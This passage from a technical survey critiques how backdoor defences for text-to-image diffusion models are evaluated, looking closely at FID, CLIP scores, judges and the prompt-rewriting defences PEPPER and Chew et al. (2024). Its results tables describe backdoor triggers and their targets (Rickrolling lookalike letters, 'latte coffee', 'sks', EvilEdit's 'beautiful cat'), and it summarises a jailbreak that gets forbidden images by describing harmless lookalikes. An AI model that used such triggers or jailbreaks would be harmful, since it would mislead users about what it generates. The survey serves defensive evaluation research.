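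Six sets are too few to establish that density or rank is the cause. Both properties clearly separate the two face sets from the other four, but they do not explain the differences among those four. COCO is slightly denser than MJHQ-30K and has a slightly lower rank, yet FID rises on COCO and stays nearly flat on MJHQ-30K. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may also be better at some subjects than others.

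The FID formula suggests a more direct explanation. Let $g$ be the gap between the average features of the photographs and those of the original generated images, and let $v$ be the shift caused by a change to the model or its settings. The mean term becomes

$$\|g + v\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + 2\,g \cdot v + \|v\|^2.$$

A shift towards the photographs makes $g \cdot v$ negative, which can lower this term whether or not the pictures improve, as with the noise pattern in *AdvFD*. Lee and Kim found that extra steps shifted the average in a similar direction in all six comparisons. Along the top direction, this shift was towards the face photographs but away from the photographs in COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet.

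A different extractor or formula may not solve the problem either, because any useful distance tends to fall when images become more like the reference images. Lee and Pak repeated their tests with the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features and with KID, the kernel distance on Inception features. The slopes still differed between reference sets, and density accounted for 83% of the variation with DINOv2 and 76% with KID. These tests show that the choice of photographs still matters, but they do not show that each score gets worse on COCO when images improve.

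Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated reference sets, such as the face dataset FFHQ, or reporting the two properties alongside FID. For a backdoor defence, a test on faces alone would miss damage to images of dogs, landscapes and other subjects. A face test could be a useful addition when the target is a person, as in Rickrolling.

### What FID can still show about a defence

The reversals came from changing the guidance scale or the number of steps, and a good defence test keeps both fixed. A rise in FID much larger than the variation between seeds then shows that the defence changed the model's output.

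In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) found that FID was reliably higher for larger changes of several kinds. Chen altered the Inception features of real images by a small and a large amount, with 200 images per set. The larger change gave the higher FID in 98 of 100 trials when the average shifted, and in all 100 when the correlations changed or the features moved outside the range of real images.

When the images lost variety, FID gave the larger change the higher score in only 27 of 100 trials. The cause is probably finite-sample bias, which shrinks as the images become more alike. But FID did better when whole subjects disappeared. After Chen removed two of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a test based on FID detected the change in 93% of trials. The missing categories would normally make up 20% of the images, compared with 3% for the engineers' dogs.

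A rise in FID does not show that the images got worse. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator to match photographs in the features of SigLIP 2, its FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71 even though objects in the images had better structure.

Using the clean model's own outputs as the reference avoids the reversal in the mean term, though it limits the comparison to a narrower question. The starting gap $g$ is then zero apart from sampling error, so a shift in any direction raises the mean term.

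The drawback of comparing with the clean model's images is that small shifts are harder to detect. In Lee and Kim's comparison with COCO, the gap between the means along the top direction was about 1.7. A further shift of 0.2 along it would raise or lower FID against the photographs by about 0.7, depending on which way it went. The same shift would add only 0.04 to FID against the clean model's images, which could easily fall below the noise floor.

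Neither Lee and Kim nor Lee and Pak tested a backdoor defence, so their results don't show how often a defence causes a reversal. A reversal could happen even with fixed settings, because retraining that weakened the model's response to prompts would act much like lower guidance. If the effect matched a drop in the guidance scale from 7.5 to 5.5, FID against COCO would improve from 14.1 to 12.0 while ImageReward halved.

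Precision and recall can help to identify such a change. An evaluator can compute both for the defended model, using the clean model's images as the reference, and then for a second set of images from the clean model with new seeds. The second set provides a baseline, because even good images do not score 1. For example, Yang and colleagues compared real ImageNet validation photographs with the training photographs and got a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. If the defended model's precision falls below the baseline, more of its images lie outside the clean model's usual range, and people should look at those images to see whether they are damaged or just different.

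## Tests of whether images still match their prompts

People can see damage in a suspicious image without knowing its prompt, but they need the prompt to tell whether the image matches it. FID, precision and recall don't use the prompts, so researchers usually add the CLIP score, which compares each image with its own prompt.

### How the CLIP score works

The evaluator runs the image through one half of CLIP to get a list of features $v$, and the prompt through the other half to get a list $c$. The score is based on their cosine similarity,

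$$\cos(v,c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\|v\|\,\|c\|},$$

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Even a good match scores far below 1. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the measure for judging image captions. They used a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32 and saw values from about 0 to 0.4.

Hessel and colleagues replaced negative similarities with 0 and multiplied the rest by 2.5 to spread these values over a wider range. Others multiply by 100, as *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) does, and some papers report the plain cosine. The same similarity can therefore appear as 0.30, 0.75 or 30. Hessel and colleagues warn that the factor of 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32, because other versions of CLIP may give a different range. Scores are comparable only if the CLIP version and the scaling are the same.

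A model's CLIP score is the average over its prompts. If every $v_i$ and $c_i$ is scaled to length 1, this average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \cdot c_i.$$

If the evaluator shuffles the images at random, the expected average score becomes $\bar v \cdot \bar c$, where $\bar v$ and $\bar c$ are the mean image and prompt features. Only the difference between the original and shuffled scores depends on each prompt getting the right image. The shuffled score takes almost no computation, and it shows how much of a reported score would remain if the model ignored its prompts.

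Hessel and colleagues tested how well the score detects wrong pairings. When they compared a correct and a wrong caption for the same photograph, the correct one scored higher 99.3% of the time. When the wrong caption differed by a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the figure was 87.2% over 32,000 images. In another test, on clip art, accuracy was 53%, close to guessing, when they shuffled the images.

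Drawing a cat instead of a dog gets a single noun wrong, so the CLIP score should fall for most of the engineers' dog prompts. But the drop could be hard to see in the average score. If 300 pictures out of 10,000 each lose 5 points on the 100-point scale, the average falls by only 0.15.

Errors are harder to detect when the wrong caption describes a similar scene. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (Weng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gave every COCO photograph the caption of a different but similar photograph. Two annotators checked a sample, and both rejected an estimated 61% of the new captions. The paper then used 22 image-text models to measure the effect on these rejected pairs. Neighbourhood agreement, which checks whether similar images have similar captions, fell only from 0.256 to 0.197, but the share of images and captions whose assigned partner ranked first fell from 56.0%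 to 2.5%.

An evaluator can run the same ranking test on a defended model by scoring each image against every prompt in the test and counting how often the image's own prompt ranks first. The evaluator also needs the model's score from before the defence as a baseline, because the correct prompt often fails to rank first even for images that match it.

### Scoring against the benign prompt or the target

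In a backdoor test, what a CLIP score measures depends on which prompt produced the image and which text the image is compared with. Zhai and colleagues computed FID on benign captions, but both of their CLIP scores used images made from triggered prompts. One score compared these images with the target description and the other with the original benign text. Both measured the attack's strength, so neither showed whether images made from benign prompts still matched those prompts.

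| Image made from | Text used for the score | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | The same prompt | Ordinary prompts still work |
| Triggered prompt | Description of the target | The backdoor is still active |
| Triggered prompt | The prompt without its trigger | The user gets the requested image despite the trigger |

A low score against the target does not by itself show that the repair succeeded. A defended model that returned grey static for every triggered prompt would score low against both the target and what the user asked for.

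### How FID and the CLIP score came to be reported together

The practice of pairing FID with the CLIP score comes from general research on image generation. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen model, describes FID as the main automatic measure of image fidelity and the CLIP score as the main one for agreement with the text. It also points out weaknesses in both and adds human ratings.

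A year later, *SDXL* (2023) called it common practice to report both FID and CLIP scores on COCO, but showed that they can mislead. People clearly preferred images from its new version of Stable Diffusion, even though that version had the worst FID of the three compared and only slightly better CLIP scores.

Backdoor researchers also adopted FID and the CLIP score. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses both to check that an attacked model still works normally, and justifies the choice by convention, as "following most T2I [text-to-image] synthesis works". Researchers had mostly used the two scores to compare whole models, but a backdoor or a defence may damage a model's handling of only a few words.

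### Do average scores show that utility is unaffected?

Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, show how much an argument can depend on these averages. They planted backdoors in every combination of Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders, targeting whole scenes, objects, styles and actions. The study tests only attacks, but a paper on a defence could make the same argument from the same kinds of scores.

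The paper uses 10,000 COCO captions to compute FID but only 50 to compute the CLIP score on benign prompts. The clean model had a CLIP score of 15.03. The text gives a range of 13.8 to 15.8 for the attacked models, although the lowest value in the table is 14.44. The paper concludes that the model's utility is "unaffected". FID was 24.46 for the clean model and ranged from 24.34 to 26.04 for the attacked ones.

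Fifty captions are too few for that conclusion. If the change in CLIP score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% margin of error for the average change is about 0.8 points with 50 captions and 0.06 with 10,000. Every change in the table is within the 0.8-point margin, but a real loss of half a point would be too. A small sample can also miss a word that the defence has damaged. If 3% of captions mention a dog, there is a 22% chance that none of the 50 mentions one.

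The clean model's score is also strangely low. Chen, Jeong and colleagues report 15.20 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on benign captions, while *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* gives more than 25 for that model on COCO captions at every guidance scale in its table. When the attack in Chen, Jeong and colleagues' tests replaced whole scenes, the resulting images scored an average of 29.77 against the target descriptions, nearly twice the score for benign prompts.

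A different version of CLIP may explain part of this gap. Or the evaluation may have paired images with the wrong captions, which would keep the average near 15 whatever the attack did. The published figures don't settle the question, but shuffling the 50 captions and rescoring the images would. If the score hardly fell, it would not be measuring prompt meaning.

Even if the score works as intended, the averages rule out only a large, general decline in how well images match their prompts. There could still be a smaller decline, or a severe one limited to a few subjects.

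### A better FID with a worse match

In other cases the CLIP score reveals damage that FID misses. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies memorisation, in which a model reproduces images from its training data. The experiments do not involve backdoors, but suppressing a memorised image, like removing a backdoor, may also weaken the model's response to the prompt.

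Two of the methods they tested had better FID than their own but produced images that matched the prompts poorly. Random token addition inserts random tokens into the prompt. Dynamic opposite guidance pushes the image away from the prompt early in denoising, then returns to normal guidance. The table compares settings that reduced copying by similar amounts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP scores are unscaled cosine similarities.

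| Method | Similarity to training image | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| Random token addition | 0.191 | 0.239 |
| Dynamic opposite guidance | 0.193 | 0.232 |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.158 | 0.259 |

Anyone choosing by FID alone would have preferred the two methods whose images matched their prompts less well. Both methods also produced more varied images, and greater variety can lower FID whether or not the images follow the prompt.

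The fall from 0.301 is harder to interpret than the differences between the methods. The training images came with these captions, so some loss may be unavoidable when the model stops copying those images. Some prompts were headlines, such as "Donna Tartt's The Goldfinch Scores Film Adaptation", and it is not obvious what a correct picture would show.

### What the CLIP score misses

The Imagen paper calls CLIP "ineffective at counting", which is one reason its evaluation used human raters. If a defended model draws two dogs when the prompt asks for three, the CLIP score may barely change.

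Relations and word order are difficult too, because "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" contain the same words. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) presents a scorer designed for such cases. Even this scorer chose the right caption only 85.75% of the time on ARO, a benchmark that tests attributes, relations and word order. With shuffled images, it still chose the original caption 48.75% of the time. This control is useful because a scorer can do well on such tests by ignoring the image and choosing the more natural sentence.

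Small errors in a long description also have little effect on the CLIP score. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), altering the captions of 22,000 images lowered the median cosine similarity only from 0.303 to 0.294. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens and the captions averaged 150 words, so in 43% of cases the altered text came after the cut-off and the score did not change.

There is also no fixed score that separates right images from wrong ones. In *FINEMATCH* (2024), a collection of captions with deliberate mistakes, the average similarity between images and captions was between 0.30 and 0.35. Correct pairs can score much lower. When Chen, Jeong and colleagues attacked all three encoders, nearly all the images showed the target, either a style or a whole scene. But the average CLIP score against the target description was 20.68 for styles and 29.77 for scenes, so a score of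 25 can be good for one prompt and poor for another.

CLIP scores may also favour generated images. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that images from Stable Diffusion and LAFITE, an earlier generator, scored higher than real COCO photographs with their own captions, although human raters thought the real photographs matched best.

CLIP is a flawed scorer partly because many generators were built with it. *TeTIm-Eval* (2022) warns that some generators use CLIP directly and that developers used it to filter the training data of others, including Stable Diffusion. If CLIP doesn't distinguish two descriptions, the generator may draw the wrong one and CLIP may still score the image as a match. An image-text model from another family can provide a second check, although it may share some of CLIP's weaknesses.

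The problem is more serious if the attacker altered the generator's own CLIP encoder, as in Rickrolling. If an evaluator used that encoder to score a triggered prompt about boats, a picture of Astley would score well because the encoder would represent the prompt as a description of him. The evaluator must therefore use an unaltered copy of CLIP, and the same copy before and after the defence.

Even a clean CLIP scorer may process the Cyrillic "o" in a Rickrolling prompt differently from the Latin "o", so the evaluator should restore the Latin letter before scoring. When the trigger is an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful car", the evaluator should keep it, because a user who types it wants an image of a beautiful car.

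### Question-answering checks and judges

Asking questions about an image can test details that a single similarity score combines. TIFA, an early method of this kind, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with known answers. For "three dogs on a beach", the questions might include what animals are in the picture and how many there are. A second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. The single question "Is there a dog?" could be enough for the engineers to find their fault.

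Soft-TIFA, a later version of TIFA, replaces right-or-wrong marks with the probability that the question-answering model gives to the correct answer. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. If a method generates its own questions, the evaluator should generate them once from the original prompt and use them for both image models. Otherwise a change in the questions could look like a change in the images.

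A vision-language judge is a model that takes a prompt and an image as input and outputs a rating. *DEPICT* (2026) compares question-answering methods with human ratings on three collections of generated images, while *VIF-Bench* (2026) and *ImagenWorld* (2026) test judges. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a method and the human raters rank all the images in the same order.

| Method | Images tested | Correlation with people |
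|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | GenAI-Bench | 0.55 |
| VQAScore | TIFA160 | 0.70 |
| VQAScore | RichHF-18K | 0.48 |
| Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL-8B | GenAI-Bench | 0.48 |
| Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL-8B | TIFA160 | 0.68 |
| Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL-8B | RichHF-18K | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 as judge | *VIF-Bench*, following text instructions | 0.69 |
| Vision-language judge | *ImagenWorld*, relevance to the prompt | 0.70 |

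Neither question-answering method was best on all three collections. In *VIF-Bench*, GPT-5 agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, which was a correlation of only 0.63. That test used 168 images generated from text and several reference pictures. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found similar agreement on 120 images. Its judge's ratings of prompt alignment and image quality each correlated at 0.71 or higher with the average of three annotators' ratings.

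Automated scores agree less with people on some tasks. In *KnowVis* (2026), which tests prompts that require factual knowledge, VQAScore's correlations with human answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.25. In *GenArena* (2026), the best Qwen3-VL model tested picked the image people preferred in 68.0% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The judge in *ImagenWorld* was too lenient about visible flaws such as unreadable text, so a good rating for prompt relevance does not show that the image is undamaged.

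Judges also reject correct images. Weng and colleagues used the model Qwen3.8-27B to check captions, and it marked 11% of the original COCO captions as wrong. If a judge with that false-alarm rate catches 90% of real errors, and a defence makes 3% of previously correct images wrong, the judge's rejection rate rises from 11% to about 13.4%. The evaluator therefore needs the judge's rejection rate on images from before the defence for comparison.

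Human raters are still needed to check the automatic methods, particularly for counts, relations and unfamiliar subjects. Raters also make mistakes, and captions can be faulty. Both annotators in Weng and colleagues' study rejected 3 of 50 original pairs. Several raters should judge each image without knowing which model made it. The Imagen researchers collected 51 ratings of text alignment per image for 200 COCO captions. A test of that size can measure overall agreement with prompts, but checking for damage to a particular word requires many prompts that contain it.

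### Comparing the same prompt before and after a defence

All of these methods become more sensitive when the evaluator compares images in pairs. For each benign prompt, the evaluator generates one image before the defence and one after it, with the same seed, number of steps and guidance scale. The change in score for prompt $i$ is

$$d_i = s(\text{image after}, \text{prompt}_i) - s(\text{image before}, \text{prompt}_i),$$

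where $s$ is the CLIP score or another measure of how well the image matches the prompt. This removes most of the variation that arises because some prompts score higher than others. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points in both sets, and the scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the difference is $2 \times 4^2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 6.4$. With unrelated prompts it would be 32, so the paired test needs only a fifth as many images for the same precision. If there are several seeds for each prompt, the evaluator should average their differences before calculating the margin of error.

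The individual differences $d_i$ are often more informative than their average. Lian and colleagues tested their method on 500 COCO prompts unrelated to memorised images, and the average CLIP score rose from 0.3386 to 0.3390. That result could come from almost no change to any image, or from gains on half the prompts and losses on the other half. Sorting the prompts by $d_i$ would show which happened.

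In the engineers' test, many of the 300 dog prompts would probably be among the largest losses, even though the average moved by only 0.15. Some large losses will happen by chance, so the engineers should also compare two sets of images that the original model made with different seeds. If the defended model has many more large losses than this comparison shows, or if those losses fall mostly on one subject, the defence has probably caused damage.

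When a test marks each image as right or wrong, the evaluator should count changes in both directions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the defence changes 50 results from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, although the results changed for 98 prompts.

Evaluators can also compare the two images directly. A common measure is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the features at each position:

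$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot (\hat x^l_{hw} - \hat y^l_{hw}) \right\|^2.$$

Here $\hat x^l_{hw}$ and $\hat y^l_{hw}$ are the two images' features in layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, scaled to length 1. The layer has $H_l \times W_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ multiply the features one by one and are learned from human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater visible difference.

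Lian and colleagues use LPIPS to measure variety, so they treat a higher value as better. In a before-and-after comparison, a higher value only means that the image changed more.

An image can change and still match its prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and the original model draws a brown dog sitting on the left. With the same seed, the defended model draws a white dog running on the right. LPIPS will be high because the pictures differ almost everywhere, but both match the prompt. If the defended model instead replaces the original dog with a cat and leaves the beach unchanged, LPIPS may be lower even though the picture no longer matches the prompt.

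LPIPS is useful for finding images to inspect, especially when the CLIP score also falls or the answer to a question about the prompt changes. It doesn't show which image is correct. The earlier image may have been wrong, so a large change could be an improvement.

### Scoring images from rewritten prompts

When a defence rewrites prompts, the evaluator must score the image against the user's original words. If PEPPER turns "latte coffee" into "beige beverage" and the model draws a glass of iced tea, the image may match the rewritten prompt, but it doesn't show the latte the user asked for.

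The same rule applies to question-answering checks and to human raters, who should see only the original request. Otherwise the checks would test whether the picture contains a beige beverage, and the picture of iced tea would pass.

Scoring the image against the rewritten prompt as well as the original can help locate an error. If the image matches the rewritten prompt but not the original, the rewriting lost the meaning. If it matches neither, the model may have failed to generate what the rewritten prompt described. Long rewritten prompts need a scoring method that can handle their full length, because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens.

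## Trials of defences that rewrite the prompt

Two published defences rewrite every prompt before it reaches the model. Neither changes the model's weights, but in tests they moved FID by as much as 29 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The older one, from 2024, misspells or replaces words. The newer one, PEPPER, has a language model describe the same scene in other words.

### How new wording changes the image

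The denoising network uses the text embedding at every step, so a new wording can change the picture even though the network is the same. Let $c$ be the embedding of the original prompt and $c'$ the embedding of the rewritten one. If both images start from the same noise, the first guided noise estimate changes by

$$\omega(\epsilon_{c'} - \epsilon_c),$$

where $\omega$ is the guidance scale. Each later step then starts from a latent that already differs, so the two pictures can drift far apart. A typing error may be enough, because the text encoder splits "beautful" into different tokens from "beautiful".

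A backdoor responds to the trigger's embedding and sometimes to similar ones. Rewriting the prompt can move it away from these embeddings, and the defence relies on this. But the defender doesn't know which prompts contain a trigger, so they have to rewrite all of them, including the benign ones. FID on benign prompts is supposed to show how much this harms image quality and prompt meaning.

### Typing errors and synonyms

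Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, proposed four kinds of edit:

- A dictionary replaces non-Latin characters with the Latin letters they resemble.
- A program swaps words for synonyms.
- A translation model puts some words into another language, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato".
- Random edits delete, insert or swap letters.

To explain why such small edits can work, they plotted text embeddings before and after an attack. Textual Inversion had moved "beautiful car" next to its target, "chow chow". Before the attack, the phrase was close to variants such as "beautiful automobile", so replacing it with one of them should make the model generate a car again.

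The researchers ran the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to classify whether an image showed the target. For FID, they followed a setup from Chou and colleagues and sampled 3,000 benign captions from CelebA-Dialog, a collection of captioned celebrity portraits. They say only that the reference set consisted of real images. In the table, the result before each arrow is for the backdoored model without a defence, and the result after it is for the same model with edited prompts. "[V]" is a made-up token.

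| Attack | Trigger | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two lookalikes of "o" | 1.00 → 0.00 | 41.36 → 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 0.99 → 0.28 | 28.92 → 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 1.00 → 0.30 | 38.67 → 26.12 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 1.00 → 0.00 | 37.97 → 31.13 |
| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 1.00 → 0.00 | 41.85 → 31.07 |

FID fell by 18% to 32% in every case. Chew and colleagues took this as a sign that the edits disrupted the captions' meaning only "within an acceptable range".

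A lower FID doesn't show that the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, because FID doesn't use the captions. The settings behind these numbers make that inference look even weaker. For Rickrolling, the program used only the lookalike dictionary and random letter edits, and was set to edit half the words. The dictionary has nothing to replace in an ordinary English caption, so the fall from 41.36 to 31.25 almost certainly came from the random letter edits. For "latte coffee", the program could edit every word, with no limit on how far the meaning could shift, and FID still fell by 6 points.

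Misspelt prompts can lower FID. Suppose, for example, that one feature measures how broadly a person smiles, and half of the captions mention a smile. In the photographs, the feature is 1 for these captions and 0 for the rest. The undefended model exaggerates the smiles, so its values are 2 and 0. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1 instead of 0.5, so the feature adds 0.50 to FID.

Now suppose typing errors make the model ignore half of the requests for a smile. The mean falls to 0.5, the correct value, and the standard deviation falls to 0.87. The feature then adds only 0.13 to FID, although half of the people who should be smiling no longer are.

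Nobody knows whether this happened in the 2024 tests. The edits may instead have changed the framing or variety of the portraits, and with only 3,000 images, a change in variety also changes the score's bias. Checking the images against the unedited captions would have settled the question.

The undefended scores are also hard to interpret. The two VillanDiffusion models scored 28.92 and 38.67 before any defence, although both had learned to produce a cat image and the paper describes the same training for both. FID on these captions can therefore differ by nearly 10 points between two similar models. The paper reports no score for the clean model, so it's unclear whether the edited prompts brought the portraits closer to what the model produced before the attack.

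The ASR results are probably a best case, because the researchers chose different settings for each attack and left a common setting for future work. A real defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. Only the settings for "mignneko" included synonyms, and none included translation, so the table contains no evidence about how translation affects FID.

Against Rickrolling, the dictionary alone should remove the trigger without changing an English caption. The typing errors probably caused the whole change in FID and may have been unnecessary. The dictionary could spoil a prompt written in Armenian or Russian, but a test with English captions can't detect that.

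### How PEPPER rewrites a prompt

The PEPPER paper, first posted by Chew and colleagues in November 2025, explains why replacing words with synonyms may not be enough to stop a backdoor attack. After EvilEdit had redirected "beautiful cat" to a zebra, the prompt "pretty neko", which uses the Japanese word for cat, also produced a zebra because the attack had affected similar phrases as well as the trigger. A rewritten prompt therefore has to differ more in meaning while still describing something that looks like a cat.

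PEPPER uses the language model GPT-4.1 to generate "sensory synonyms", words with a different meaning that should look the same in a picture. The instruction to the model gives watermelon juice as a substitute for blood. The idea comes from a jailbreak that gets forbidden images out of a generator by describing something harmless that looks similar.

The instruction is also to lengthen the caption slightly with small details that don't interfere with the original request. Several attacks had been less effective on long captions, so the extra words may weaken the trigger's effect.

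Some of the published rewrites stay close to the request. For example, a bathroom sink with a large mirror becomes a porcelain washbasin with a glass panel that reflects the room. Others risk departing from it. A "beautiful car" becomes a "stunning metallic chariot" parked on a city street, and a stone tower becomes a granite pillar. One VillanDiffusion trigger, "sks", is also the name of a rifle, and PEPPER turned "a photo of sks" into a workbench with several rifles and boxes of ammunition.

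The image model may still draw a car, because the rewritten caption also mentions glossy paint and a street. But if it produced a well-lit image of a horse-drawn chariot, FID could not detect the mistake.

### What PEPPER did to ASR and FID

The researchers tested PEPPER on short "a photo of" prompts and on 100 longer COCO captions. They computed FID on benign captions, but the paper doesn't give the reference set or the number of images. The FID tests probably used more than 100 images, because scores in the twenties would be surprisingly low for so few.

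The table gives results without a defence and with PEPPER, using CLIP to measure ASR. The first two triggers are an Oriya letter and an Armenian letter that resemble "o".

| Attack and trigger | ASR, long prompts | FID, long prompts | ASR, short prompts | FID, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Oriya letter | 0.50 → 0.00 | 23.38 → 31.76 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 12.71 → 27.03 |
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 0.67 → 0.00 | 23.38 → 31.76 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 12.71 → 27.03 |
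| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 1.00 → 0.81 | 27.18 → 35.77 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 26.58 → 32.41 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 0.43 → 0.03 | 28.74 → 36.37 | 0.56 → 0.00 | 26.71 → 34.72 |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 0.50 → 0.17 | 32.43 → 42.85 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 79.92 → 74.80 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 0.30 → 0.00 | 22.66 → 32.10 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 13.39 → 33.54 |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 0.21 → 0.00 | 22.86 → 32.38 | 1.00 → 0.01 | 12.00 → 36.33 |
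| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 0.02 → 0.03 | 23.66 → 32.11 | 1.00 → 0.32 | 21.60 → 50.38 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 0.00 → 0.01 | 24.04 → 32.50 | 1.00 → 0.01 | 12.05 → 37.95 |

PEPPER worked well against the two attacks on the text encoder, Rickrolling and Textual Inversion. It failed against "latte coffee", where the target still appeared in 81% of images for long prompts and in all images for short ones. EvilEdit had almost no effect on long prompts even without the defence, so PEPPER raised FID by about 8.5 points there without reducing ASR.

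For long prompts, FID rose by 7.6 to 10.4 points in every row, or 27% to 42%. Chew and colleagues call the change slight, but the score for Rickrolling rose from 23.38 without the defence to 31.76 with it, which the second score alone does not show. The increase was similar for all four attacks, which suggests that the cause was the rewriting rather than a peculiarity of one backdoored model.

Short prompts gave a wider range of results. FID roughly tripled for "mb pen" and for Textual Inversion with "[V]", but it fell for VillanDiffusion with "[V]". The VillanDiffusion model had an FID of 79.92 with no defence, so the attack may already have spoiled its images for short benign prompts. The same Rickrolling model scored 12.71 with short prompts and 23.38 with long ones, so each score needs comparing with the undefended score for the same kind of prompt.

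The choice of language model also affected FID. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma 3 4B, a small model with downloadable weights, and described the results on long prompts as comparable. ASR was similar or lower in most cases, but FID was 3.8 to 9.5 points higher for every trigger outside Rickrolling. For the trigger "sks", FID was 45.84 with Gemma, 36.37 with GPT-4.1 and 28.74 with no defence.

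With Gemma, the two Rickrolling triggers gave FIDs of 34.77 and 31.76, although in every other Rickrolling test of PEPPER alone both triggers had the same FID. The second figure matches the GPT-4.1 result to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error.

A larger puzzle concerns the combination of PEPPER with T2IShield, a defence that looks for triggers in the cross-attention maps. On long prompts, the increase in FID all but disappeared for every trigger except "sks". The table shows five of the nine triggers:

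| Attack and trigger | No defence | PEPPER | T2IShield with PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Oriya letter | 23.38 | 31.76 | 23.31 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 27.18 | 35.77 | 27.30 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 28.74 | 36.37 | 34.62 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 22.66 | 32.10 | 22.63 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 24.04 | 32.50 | 23.69 |

If PEPPER had rewritten the benign captions in the combined test, most of its effect on the images should have remained. It did remain for Rickrolling with short prompts, where the FID was 29.28, against 12.71 without a defence. One possible explanation is that the benign long captions went to the model unchanged. The result for "sks" doesn't rule this out, because T2IShield alone had already raised that score to 37.82. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so these scores are weak evidence that adding T2IShield removes the harm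 that rewriting does to benign images.

### Why the lowest FID can belong to a failed defence

Chew and colleagues also tested T2IShield alone. The table compares it with PEPPER on short prompts for two of the triggers, with ASR again measured using CLIP.

| Attack and trigger | Defence | FID | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | None | 12.71 | 1.00 |
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | T2IShield | 11.94 | 0.71 |
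| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | PEPPER | 27.03 | 0.00 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | None | 13.39 | 1.00 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | T2IShield | 55.12 | 1.00 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | PEPPER | 33.54 | 0.00 |

Against Rickrolling, T2IShield had the best FID, 0.77 points lower than with no defence, but the target still appeared in 71% of the images. The 0.77-point difference may be random variation, since the paper gives no spread over repeated runs.

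A cautious rewrite of the prompt could likewise keep FID low while leaving the backdoor working. If a defence only swapped phrases such as "beautiful cat" for "pretty neko", benign images would probably change little and FID would stay low. But the new phrase would still be one that EvilEdit has redirected, so the model would still draw the zebra.

Evaluators should therefore first set a maximum acceptable ASR, then compare FID only among the defences that meet it. In this table, only PEPPER meets a limit of 0.05. Its FID of 27.03 for Rickrolling is then best compared with the baseline of 12.71, not with T2IShield's score.

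A larger rise in FID doesn't guarantee a lower attack success rate. Against Textual Inversion, T2IShield raised FID by 41.7 points, about twice as much as PEPPER did, yet every triggered image still showed the target.

FID scores from the 2024 paper and the PEPPER paper can't be compared directly, because the 2024 test used captions of celebrity portraits, and the reference set and number of images in the PEPPER test are unknown. For Rickrolling, the final scores were close, at 31.25 for the 2024 method and 31.76 for PEPPER on long prompts, although the 2024 method's score had fallen by 10 points from its baseline while PEPPER's had risen by 8. These changes can't rank the two methods either, because the same problems with the tests affect them.

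### Did only the style change?

Chew and colleagues attribute PEPPER's higher FID to small visual adjustments and argue that the main content survives. This is plausible, because many of the rewritten captions include phrases about a high-resolution photograph or soft sunlight that the originals lack. Such phrases could change the lighting and finish of the images and raise FID even if each picture still showed the right things.

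But the rewrites also add objects and replace the words for the main subject. These changes could also raise FID, for example if a car became a chariot. The paper supports its explanation with sample images, which can show that meaning sometimes survives but not how often.

An experiment could separate these causes by using the same seeds with five versions of each benign caption:

- the original caption
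- the original with only the style phrases added
- the original with only the extra objects added
- the original with only its main words replaced
- the full PEPPER rewrite

The evaluator would compute FID for each version against the same reference set and check whether every image matches the original caption, for example whether it shows a car. Running the test on the clean model would also rule out side effects of the backdoor.

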